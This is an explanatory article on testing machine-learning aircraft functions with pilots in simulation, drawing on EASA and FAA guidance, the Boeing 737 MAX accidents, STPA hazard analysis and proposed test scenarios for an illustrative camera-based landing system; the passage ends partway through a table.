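# Verifying and validating machine-learning flight functions by simulating how pilots interact with them

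## What is a machine-learning flight function, and what must testing show about it?

A flight function is something an aircraft system does that affects how the aircraft flies, such as guiding it to a runway, keeping it clear of other traffic or advising the crew. In a machine-learning flight function, at least one component learned its behaviour from data, whereas a conventional function follows rules that engineers wrote. Proposed systems find a runway in a camera image, steer an airliner from the gate to the runway, or pick out a radio frequency from a controller's spoken instruction. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first such functions the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves will probably be runway-overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. Most near-term designs keep a pilot who can overrule the function, so evidence of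 safety has to cover how the pilot interacts with it.

### Behaviour from rules and behaviour from data

Engineers build conventional aircraft software from written requirements. They break the requirements for the aircraft down into requirements for each system and each piece of software, then write code to satisfy them. A tester can check whether the code meets any given requirement.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, by Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA (2024), describes supervised learning, the usual way to build a learned component. Developers collect examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs of runways on which people have marked the four corners. They also choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, these are the weights and biases in layers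 of simple connected units. A learning algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the results are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Developers keep some examples out of this process, using a validation set to tune the model and a test set to judge the finished one.

A trained network may work very well, but engineers cannot read from it why a given patch of pixels counts as the edge of a runway. They can still write a requirement for the whole system, such as placing the aircraft within a set number of metres of its true position, but they cannot break it down into requirements for each part of the network, as they would with ordinary code. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) therefore keeps requirements-based methods for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for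 the parts that learn. Developers have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs well on data absent from its training (generalisation), and that it keeps performing in all foreseeable conditions (robustness).

Safety engineers ordinarily assign a probability of failure to hardware, which breaks at random, but not to software, where they rely on disciplined development to keep errors rare. A neural network fits neither case, because it can give wrong answers for some fraction of its inputs even when the hardware works and the code is correct. That fraction depends on the conditions in which the aircraft flies.

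Some learned systems keep adjusting their parameters in use, which makes testing difficult because the model in service is no longer the one that testers evaluated. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes such online learning and covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. As Agogino and colleagues explain, developers can still gather data in service, retrain on the ground and install a new frozen model, which then needs its own evidence. The functions discussed from here on are frozen unless stated otherwise.

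### An illustrative landing system

An invented example will illustrate the later points. A camera in the nose of an aeroplane photographs the scene ahead during an approach. A neural network finds the runway in each picture and locates its corners. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and smooths the estimate over successive pictures to limit the effect of one bad frame. It then computes how far the aircraft is from the desired glide path, sideways and vertically, and the autopilot steers to correct the error. The system also estimates the uncertainty of each position, and if the uncertainty passes a threshold, it alerts the pilot to take over.

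Most of this example has a real counterpart in the Visual Landing System, which the company Daedalean built and EASA uses as a worked case. It serves light aircraft on hard-surfaced runways, by day and in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a camera. The prototype showed its guidance on a cockpit display, alongside an enlarged view of the runway and the corners the network had found. A pilot could check the guidance at a glance, because accurately placed corners imply an accurate position. The system switched off its outputs when the uncertainty was high or the image was too unlike the training data. Its developers discussed a link to an autopilot but did not include one in the flight tests, so the autopilot and the takeover alert in the example are additions.

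Such a system can fail in ways that place very different demands on the pilot. It may raise the alert during a good approach, which adds some workload and perhaps a second landing attempt. It may raise a justified alert so close to the ground that the pilot has only seconds to respond. Or the position estimate may drift while the computed uncertainty stays low, so that no alert comes. In this silent failure, the pilot must notice the error unless another system catches it.

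### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the intended use. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on large aeroplanes, calls for developers to validate that requirements are complete and correct and to verify that the design satisfies them.

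Suppose the landing system has to sound its alert within one second of the uncertainty passing the threshold. An engineer with a stopwatch can verify that. Whether one second is soon enough, at that threshold and that height, for an ordinary pilot to look up, grasp the situation and fly the aircraft away from the ground is a matter for validation, and a stopwatch on the alert will not settle it. A system can pass verification completely and still be wrong for its use. (The "validation set" of machine learning is something else again, a batch of data for tuning a model.)

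Engineers could once test everything in simple equipment. The FAA accepts that for complex or highly integrated systems this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because there are too many. Daedalean's network, for example, took colour images of 512 by 512 pixels as input. At eight bits for each of three colours, the number of possible images is 256 raised to the power 786,432, a figure with nearly 1.9 million digits. Almost none of those images resembles anything a camera would record, but the ones that do are still far too many to test.

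Developers therefore claim only that a function works within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For the visual landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and adds brightness and contrast for the network. EASA uses "operational design domain" only for the learned component and calls the wider set of conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". A proper description gives a range and a distribution for each parameter and records how the parameters depend on one another. For example, the permitted distance might be shorter in haze. Developers use the same description to guide the collection of training data and the checks on incoming data in flight.

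Such a description can omit a relevant parameter without anyone noticing. EASA uses the word novelty for an input that lies inside the domain on every listed parameter but would lie outside it if one more were listed. If the landing system's developers listed weather and time of day but not how strongly a wet runway reflects a low sun, a glaring runway would count as an approved condition, although the training data might contain no such picture. Tests spread evenly over the listed parameters could also miss this condition, so the domain itself needs validating.

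### Failure classes and target rates

How much evidence a function needs depends on how much harm it could do. A failure condition is a failure or error together with its effects on the aircraft and the people in it. Aviation authorities sort failure conditions by severity and set a maximum rate of occurrence for each class. The FAA sets these rates for large aeroplanes; other rates apply to light aircraft.

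| Class | Effect on safety and people | Effect on the flight crew | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Slight increase in workload | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; distress, possibly injuries | Significant increase in workload | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not do their tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
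| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

The rate is a fleet-wide average, which engineers calculate by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the working lives of all aeroplanes of a type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. Developers need not prove the rate by analysis for minor failures. Catastrophic failures must meet the required rate, and no single failure, however unlikely, may lead to a catastrophe.

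The strictest value, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is based on historical accident rates. Operational and airframe causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate. The hundred was a convenient round number, so the target is best read as a convention to keep systems from making flight more dangerous than it was.

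A failure belongs in a higher class in the table if it overloads the crew, and its effect on the aeroplane often depends on whether they respond. If the landing system stops working on a clear day with the runway in sight, the pilot flies the approach by hand. The same loss just above the ground, or an undetected drift to one side, could destroy the aircraft. EASA judged that the display-only version could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class, and that linking the system to an autopilot would mean considering more severe ones.

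Where a safety argument relies on the crew, the FAA expects the developer to verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge this, and in complex situations simulator or flight tests may have to confirm their judgement. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign a probability to crew error. If the indication is recognisable and the workload tolerable, the analysis may assume that the crew completes the corrective action. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ can therefore depend on a human response that has no assigned probability. A silent failure does not give the crew the indication that this assumption requires.

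### EASA's levels of AI

The failure classes measure harm, and EASA has a separate scale for how much of the deciding and acting is handed to the machine. The table follows the version of this scale that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of civil aviation directors. The examples for Levels 1 and 2 come from the agency's 2024 concept paper, and those for Levels 0 and 3 are illustrations.

| Level | What the system does | Flight-deck example |
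|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions | Labelling and storing camera images of an approach for later study |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports the pilot in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Suggesting a radio frequency from a controller's message, which the pilot accepts or corrects |
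| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under the pilot's oversight | Taxiing along a cleared route while the crew monitor and can override |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing the aircraft after the pilots have lost consciousness |

The 2024 paper divides the upper levels further. Level 1A systems improve the information a pilot has, and Level 1B systems help the pilot choose between options. At Level 2A, the division of tasks is set in advance and the pilot keeps full authority. A Level 2B system, such as a virtual co-pilot, has some authority of its own and can redistribute tasks with the pilot during the flight. At Level 3A, a human intervenes only in response to an alert, and at Level 3B no human takes part. EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3 for comment in June 2026, and formal rules are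 in preparation.

Daedalean's display-only system is at Level 1A. EASA expected that linking it to an autopilot would move it to Level 2 or higher, but the exact level is hard to determine, as the illustrative landing system shows. If the pilot watches the whole approach and can intervene at any moment, Level 2A seems right. If the design relies on the pilot only after the alert sounds, the system moves towards Level 3A, regardless of the manual's instructions on monitoring. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt. Pilots' actual behaviour during an approach is therefore evidence about the system's classification as well as its safety.

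### Where testing takes place

Four test settings are available, in rising order of realism for the function, the aircraft and the pilot taken together.

Component tests run the learned part alone on stored data. For the landing system, engineers feed in recorded approaches and compare the computed positions with the true ones. Daedalean's developers wrote accuracy requirements as conditions on the spread of errors over sequences of images. They also divided their data by runway, so that the system could not do well just because it had trained on the same runways. Such tests are easy to repeat, but the aircraft does not respond to the output and no pilot takes part.

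In fast-time simulation, the function flies a simulated aircraft, so a bad estimate turns the aircraft and changes the next picture, and the error may then grow or die away. A pilot model, a computer description of what a pilot sees, decides and does, replaces the human pilot. Because no person has to keep up, the computer can simulate large numbers of approaches faster than real time.

Human-in-the-loop simulation puts a real pilot in a simulated cockpit and runs in real time. The pilot's surprise, distraction and misplaced trust can then affect the outcome without being programmed in. Each approach takes as long as it would in the air, so testers can complete far fewer runs.

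Flight tests put the function in a real aircraft with real light, weather and vibration. In Daedalean's flight tests, engineers compared the system's output with satellite positioning and, where the airport had one, with the radio-based instrument landing system. These tests were still not fully realistic, because the software ran on off-the-shelf computer hardware that was not certified for flight. Later stages of testing are also not more realistic in every respect. A component test may use photographs from a real camera, while a later simulator test with an experienced captain at the controls may give the network computer-generated scenery.

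## Why test the function together with a pilot, and why in simulation?

Safety assessors count on the pilot to catch certain failures, but a learned function can fail in ways that no requirement describes, so the pilot may not recognise the failure. Tests of the function alone cannot show whether the pilot notices and acts in time. Flight tests of such failures are dangerous and expensive, so testers can run only a few. Simulation is therefore the only setting where they can observe the pilot and the function together in many cases.

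*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) made an early version of this case. The report, written for NASA by the aerospace company Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, examined how engineers could assure the safety of a system that takes over part of a two-pilot crew's work. Alves and colleagues noted that aviation currently handles many safety concerns by handing authority from an automated function back to a human, a safeguard that weakens as automation takes on more of the human's role. They called for simulations with people in the loop to learn, among other things, how a pilot might distract or obstruct the system and when the system should defer to the pilot. The report appeared in May, five months before the first of two accidents in which a safety assessment had wrongly assumed that pilots would step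 in.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Safety analysis traditionally treats the human operator only as a way to reduce hazards, although humans fail too, as Wang and Pinto (2023) pointed out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can follow from a safety assessment's assumptions about pilots, although its flight-control software did not use machine learning.

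The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

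Boeing classed unintended activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Boeing's reasoning. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier controls. It also assumed that they would act immediately, without needing exceptional skill, and that if the movement continued they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim motor. Boeing concluded that pilots could react in four seconds or less, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

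Boeing already had a contrary result from a 2012 simulator run, in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". That November, one employee emailed another that "the reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The committee replied that this pilot had tried to intervene but had been too slow. One run with one pilot cannot establish how long pilots usually take to respond, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

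Boeing did run further simulator tests, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that caused the failure. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, and watched how the pilot responded. On the real aircraft, a false reading from that sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and bring up messages that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than the pilots who later met the failure in flight.

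On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, the automatic flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. After the crew briefly extended the flaps and retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and eventually the crew no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died.

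A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure that described the signs a false sensor reading might produce. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced this failure. They discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutoff position. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

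The three crews each responded differently, and none carried out the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first activation. Part of the difficulty was that MCAS pushed again after each correction by the pilots. In a presentation to the FAA after the first accident, Boeing said that during development it had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. Someone examining only the software or only the pilot could easily miss this cycle of correction and renewed push.

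The FAA assigns no probability to crew error when it approves a design, but it did when it assessed the risk of letting the MAX keep flying. In its December 2018 analysis, it assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's expected 30-year life if Boeing did not correct MCAS. If the number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, a failure rate of one in ten would mean more than 150 crashes. The committee thought one in 100 was far too optimistic. Two of the three crews described above lost their aircraft, but investigators examined those three flights because of accidents, so they cannot give the true failure rate.

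The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. If a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, the NTSB wanted it to consider how all the alerts and indications a failure could produce would affect the crew, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. This applied to the MAX and every other large aeroplane type with US approval. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked for standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and for a requirement to install them.

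### What has changed since

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), traces the four-second figure to guidance for test flights. FAA documents allow a test pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react, and manufacturers appear to have adopted the total as a design assumption for all pilots. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX's certification found no studies to support these times. FAA research on private and other general-aviation pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. A NASA study of airline pilots also found substantially longer times than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. Unlike a pilot on a routine flight, who expects no fault, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to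 do about it.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Elias (2021) describes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The Act orders an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots. Once the FAA has issued regulations based on the review, it may not approve a new or amended airliner type unless the applicant has used realistic pilot response times. Those times must be supported by test data, analysis or another technical method, and must reflect the scientific consensus. Manufacturers must also use airline pilots of varying experience in operational evaluations, and disclose the failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. The FAA informs its staff of the disclosure requirement in *N 8110.120*.

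The FAA has also replaced the 1988 safety assessment guidance that Boeing used. The FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) included sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew action, and the final 2024 version contains the previously described failure classes and conditions for relying on the crew.

There is less agreement on how to show that a design meets those conditions. In 2023 GAMA found no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment, and it urged manufacturers to develop a method. In December 2024 it published a procedure for predicting crew errors, and in 2025 it published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, a procedure for choosing test pilots who resemble the eventual users. Both are industry advice, which manufacturers are not required to follow.

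### Failures that no requirement describes

The MAX crews had a written procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but a learned function may fail in ways that no procedure covers, because nobody has listed them. Alves and colleagues discuss a neural network that correctly recognised a stop sign, then labelled it a birdcage after researchers altered the image too slightly for a person to see the difference. Such images are artificial, but they suggest that networks may rely on features that people do not notice, so a natural scene could mislead the network while looking ordinary to the pilot.

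One can object that the pilot does not need to know why the function failed. If the example landing system steers left of the runway, the correction is the same whether the cause is a dirty lens or a network error. This is a good argument where the pilot can easily check the output, as with Daedalean's cockpit display. Boeing used similar reasoning in its simulator tests, which examined the pilot's response regardless of the cause.

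The cause of an error matters because it affects how the error develops and what else the pilot has to deal with. Low sun on a wet runway might mislead the network and dazzle the pilot at the same time. It might also shift the position estimate so gradually that no single movement of the aircraft attracts attention, and the error might return after each correction. Simply moving the aircraft ten metres to the left would not reproduce these effects. Tests therefore have to expose the pilot to errors that the function really makes, in the conditions that produce them.

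### What component tests and flight tests leave out

A component test can measure how often the landing system's position estimate is wrong, and by how much, but not how long the pilot takes to respond to an alert. The component therefore gets the same score whether the pilot is fast or slow. An aeroplane descending on a three-degree glide path at 130 knots loses about 3.5 metres of height every second. If the takeover alert sounds at 60 metres, a pilot who responds in four seconds has about 46 metres left. A pilot who takes ten seconds has about 25, and the aircraft will sink further before it begins to climb.

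The function and the pilot can affect each other, so engineers can't reliably measure the function's errors and the pilot's response time separately and then combine them. A pilot who has watched a hundred perfect approaches may look away more often during the next one, and a pilot who takes over for a moment changes what the camera sees.

Flight testing includes the function, the aircraft and the pilot, but it also has limits. Wang and Pinto consider field tests necessary at some point, but impractical as the only method because testers would need to cover too many scenarios. A single aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 1,100 years, on average, to encounter a failure that occurs once in ten million flight hours. Testers can cause a failure deliberately, but they may lose the aircraft if the pilot responds as slowly as Boeing's test pilot did in 2012.

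Testers manage this danger partly by controlling when the pilot responds. Under the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, the test pilot waits a set time before responding to a malfunction. This shows whether the aircraft can recover after that delay, but not how long an unprepared pilot would take to respond, because the testers chose the delay in advance.

### What simulation can add

In a simulator, a slow response endangers no one, and testers can repeat the same failure with many pilots and reproduce the alerts, weather and workload that would accompany it. Alves and colleagues describe automated searches that combine faults in a simulated vehicle until its control system fails, which would be too dangerous in flight. They want human pilots in some of the simulations because pilots differ in their training, expectations and trust in the system.

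The argument is weakest on testing at scale. Only fast-time simulation can produce very large numbers of runs, and it depends on a pilot model. Wang and Pinto consider the human much harder to model than the machine or its surroundings. Simulation with real pilots avoids this problem but is slow, and pilots who expect trouble in a simulator may not be startled as they would be in flight. Using both kinds helps because the few runs with real pilots can reveal where the pilot model is wrong.

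The MAX also shows that a simulator can give false reassurance. Boeing used simulators throughout, and after it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a moving simulator and the rating stayed at "major". Boeing did not repeat its separate analysis of single and multiple failures after the change, and it had no simulator results for a faulty sensor combined with the alerts it would cause.

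Alves and colleagues left much of the detail open. They wrote "X" instead of numbers for how reliable, fast and accurate a simulation should show the system to be. Some of their doubts about testing apply only to systems that keep learning in service, not to a frozen function. Later work has filled in parts of the plan. EASA's learning assurance covers the training data, Wang and Pinto catalogued the available pilot models and their gaps, and GAMA's methods deal with crew errors and the choice of pilots.

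### Proof, monitors and aircraft without pilots

Some engineers would rely mainly on formal proof, which shows mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its model covers. Simulation cannot show this, however many runs are made. Alves and colleagues considered it practical to prove properties of quite large neural networks if the properties can be stated independently of the training data. They could name few examples, one being the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. A proof about the landing system as a whole would also need a mathematical description of the pilot, and would be only as reliable as that description.

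A run-time monitor, which checks the function during flight and intervenes when it breaks a rule, avoids some of these difficulties because using one doesn't require understanding how the network works. Alves and colleagues recommend monitoring throughout the system, and most of the safeguards they suggest for neural networks operate during flight. A good monitor could greatly reduce the number of errors that reach the pilot. But if it sounds an alert, testers still have to find out whether the pilot understands that alert among all the others. If it takes control, they have to find out what the pilot does when the aircraft moves unexpectedly. Proof and monitoring can both reduce the number of cases that must be tested with a pilot, but some will remain as long as a pilot is responsible for the flight.

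The most radical way to eliminate uncertainty about pilots' response times is to remove the pilot. Human error is common enough to give this idea some support. Alves and colleagues cite a review that found errors in how crews managed their tasks in 79 of 324 accidents and 231 of 470 lesser incidents. But accident records are a poor guide to how often pilots prevent accidents. On the flight before Lion Air 610, a crew kept a faulty aircraft in the air, and a count of crashes would not include their success. Without a pilot, the automation would have to handle every such failure itself, including those its designers had not foreseen. Most near-term designs keep a pilot, so the question does not arise for them.

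### The pilots' associations

Pilots' organisations want the pilot to keep the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) jointly argue that an AI system should only present options, with an explanation of how it selected them and a confidence level for each. The pilot should choose among them or reject them all, and should be able to override any automation that uses the system's output. The associations reject "black box" systems whose workings nobody can trace, and they want AI certified to the same standard as other aircraft systems.

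The associations are also wary of efforts to make pilots trust AI. They think trust should match what a system can actually do, and that over-reliance could lead pilots to neglect their own senses. They want AI to supplement pilots and never replace them. The associations have an obvious interest in keeping pilots employed, but simulator trials can test their concern about over-reliance.

Their conditions would be hard for some learned functions to meet. If "black box" covers any neural network whose individual decisions engineers cannot explain, the rule would exclude most camera-based landing systems. It would exclude far fewer systems under a looser reading that requires developers to record the inputs and outputs and explain the main influences on them.

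The right to override is easier to grant, but it protects the aircraft only if pilots know when to use it. MAX pilots could counter MCAS at any moment, yet Boeing had left the system out of their manuals. At a meeting after the first accident, a Boeing official said that the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". An official of the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, then complained to Boeing that the Lion Air crew had not even known MCAS was on board.

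## Which scenarios have to be run?

Testers have to run the scenarios in which the pilot's response determines whether an error by the function leads to an accident. A scenario defines a starting situation and the events that follow, including what the function, aircraft, surroundings and pilot do. Testers can look for scenarios in the operational design domain, a hazard analysis, reports of past incidents and what is known about human error. Even for a simple landing aid, these sources produce far more combinations than anyone could run with real pilots, so testers also need a way to choose among them.

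### Conditions from the design domain

The design domain mainly defines the surroundings in each scenario. For the illustrative landing system, testers can vary each condition the domain lists, such as visibility or distance to the runway. They should run approaches well inside the limits, at the limits and just outside them, where the function should stop guiding the aircraft and the pilot should take over.

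A domain description includes little about the pilot. It may give the lowest permitted visibility, but not whether the pilot is watching the runway or reading a chart when visibility drops below that limit.

### One unsafe control action, worked through

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a control problem, whereas many other hazard analysis methods start from a component failure. In STPA, a human or automatic controller issues commands based on feedback and an internal model of the aircraft. If that model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when every component works. STPA therefore suits learned functions, which can give wrong answers without any component failing.

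Alves and colleagues tried STPA on an automated co-pilot that lowers the landing gear. They first identified the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as touching down with the gear still up. If the pilots do not know the gear is up, the aircraft may crash or catch fire. If they notice in time, they abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around), which takes extra time and costs money but hurts nobody.

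Next they drew the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who receives which information. A human lowers the gear with a cockpit control, while the automated co-pilot sends a message over the aircraft's network. Because the two act and receive updates by different routes, they can end up with inconsistent information about the gear.

The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of error, the command and the context. For example, the automated co-pilot (controller) does not give (type) the command to lower the gear (command) before touchdown (context).

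Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The immediate cause might be that the co-pilot learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, such as particular sensor readings. An underlying cause may be a failed sensor, so that those conditions never appear to hold. The developers, in turn, may not have tested the sensor's reliability properly or included such a failure in the training.

This chain can be run directly as a scenario. The crew are on approach and intend to land. A faulty sensor keeps the automated co-pilot from lowering the gear, no warning sounds, and the human pilot is answering a radio call. The pilot should notice during the landing checks and lower the gear by hand or go around. The run passes if the aircraft has its gear locked down or is climbing before it reaches a set minimum height.

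The pilot is a controller too, so the same method applies to the pilot's part of the landing system. Suppose the unsafe action is that the pilot takes over too late after an alert. The pilot may not have heard the alert, may have thought it false, or may have taken hold of the controls without realising the autopilot was still engaged. Each cause needs a different set-up in the simulator, although all three would look alike in a record of response times.

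Alves and colleagues offered the landing-gear analysis only as an illustration. They considered STPA the most suitable method for such systems, but warned that it depends heavily on the analyst's skill and gives no guidance on timing or sequence. They also doubted that analysts could list every troublesome interaction, and wanted to link the method to simulation. A simulation run with an unexpected result can then add a cause to the analysis, and that cause can suggest more runs.

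### Incident reports and crew disconnects

Incident reports describe distractions and misunderstandings that an analyst may not think of. Alves and colleagues retell several from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US collection of reports by pilots and others. In one, a turboprop crew left late, after their passengers had spent an hour on board, and climbed among thunderstorms. One pilot was searching an electronic chart display for clear weather while the other struggled with a wrong radio frequency. Neither reset the altimeters, and the resulting error of roughly 800 feet lasted until a controller asked the crew for their altitude.

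Another report concerns a Boeing 737 crew practising a satellite-guided approach to Jacksonville in good weather. The captain accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode in which it followed his movements of the control wheel. The first officer pointed out the change, but the captain did not react. The aircraft descended to about 1,700 feet where the chart required 2,600, and the crew recovered only after both the air traffic controller and an automatic ground-proximity system had warned them.

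In a worse case, at Nagoya, Japan, the crew accidentally engaged the go-around mode just before landing, which raised the nose and added thrust. The first officer pushed the nose down against the automation instead of cancelling the mode. At that height, force on the control column did not disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft eventually stalled and hit the runway tail first.

These cases are useful starting points, but they cannot show how often such events happen, because reporting is voluntary. They also involve conventional automation, so testers have to ask what a learned function would change, for instance whether the first officer at Jacksonville could have explained a neural network's behaviour to the captain.

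For breakdowns between crew members, Alves and colleagues use three categories from a study by Bearman of incident reports from two-pilot crews. The categories carry over to a pilot and a landing function:

- In an operational disconnect, one party acts differently from what the other expects, or their plans differ. The pilot expects a go-around while the autopilot continues to the runway.
- An informational disconnect arises when the parties have different information. The computed uncertainty is rising, but the display does not show it.
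- In an evaluative disconnect, both have the same information and judge it differently. The pilot considers the approach too unstable to continue, while the function's output still rates it as acceptable.

Bearman found evaluative disconnects significantly harder to resolve than the others. This affects test design because a better display may resolve an informational disconnect but not an evaluative one. To create an evaluative disconnect, testers must give the pilot all the information the function uses, since hiding any of it would test an informational disconnect instead. They must also choose an approach near the boundary of what is acceptable.

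### Errors that AI may bring

EASA expects AI to change the errors pilots make, and its 2024 paper goes through the usual categories of human error. The tests in the table apply EASA's descriptions to the landing system.

| Error | How AI may contribute | A test with the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The system is so reliable that the pilot depends on it without understanding its limits | After a series of accurate approaches, shift the guidance to one side and measure how long the pilot follows it |
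| Commission | The pilot acts on a plausible but wrong output without checking it | Guide the aircraft towards a taxiway beside the runway |
| Omission | The pilot leaves a task undone, thinking the system will do it | Have the system handle some landing checks but leave the landing gear to the pilot |
| Slip | The pilot presses or approves the wrong thing, a growing risk as systems ask for more approvals | Ask for several confirmations in quick succession, one of which the pilot should refuse |
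| Lapse | The pilot forgets to look something up because the AI seems to have it covered | Report a changing wind early and see whether the pilot checks it again before landing |
| Mistake | The pilot misapplies the output or gives it too much weight against other information | Show confident guidance while the controller reports a vehicle on the runway |
| Confused task-sharing | The pilot does not keep to the agreed division of tasks, so it is unclear who is doing what | Hand control of speed to the pilot during the approach, then let the speed fall |

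Unlike the other items on the list, over-reliance is an attitude, so testers can see it only through the errors it produces. They also have to build it up through a run of good approaches before they can test it.

Including slips is a change from earlier practice. European rules require cockpit equipment on large aeroplanes to help crews manage errors, but exempt errors of manual flying skill because a qualified pilot should have that skill. EASA argues that slips will matter more as pilots spend more time acknowledging and approving what a system proposes. It expects errors of commission to become more likely with each step from Level 1B, where the system helps the pilot choose, to Level 2B, where the system has some authority of its own. EASA gives no error counts to support these forecasts.

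### Eleven families of scenario

The scenarios from these sources fall into eleven families. In the table, a safe outcome means the aircraft either lands within its limits for sideways position and rate of descent, or climbs away without going below a set minimum height. The criteria are examples for the landing system, and a developer would take the actual limits from the safety assessment.

| Family | Trigger | What the pilot should do | Pass criterion |
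|---|---|---|---|
| Failure after long uneventful use | The position estimate goes wrong after many accurate approaches | Notice the error and take over | The response is no slower than the safety assessment assumes |
| Silent failure | The estimate drifts sideways and no alert sounds | Compare the guidance with the view outside, then correct or go around | The aircraft stays within the sideways limit |
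| Leaving the design domain | Haze thickens beyond the permitted limit during the approach | Stop using the guidance | The pilot stops before the position error exceeds the requirement |
| Handover with little time | A justified alert sounds close to the ground | Take control and climb away | The descent stops above the minimum height |
| Disagreement | The pilot wants to go around and the autopilot steers for the runway | Override the autopilot | The first override works, and the autopilot does not steer back |
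| Wrong mode or wrong belief about who is doing what | An accidental button press disconnects the function | Notice the change and take control | The pilot is steering before the aircraft leaves its limits |
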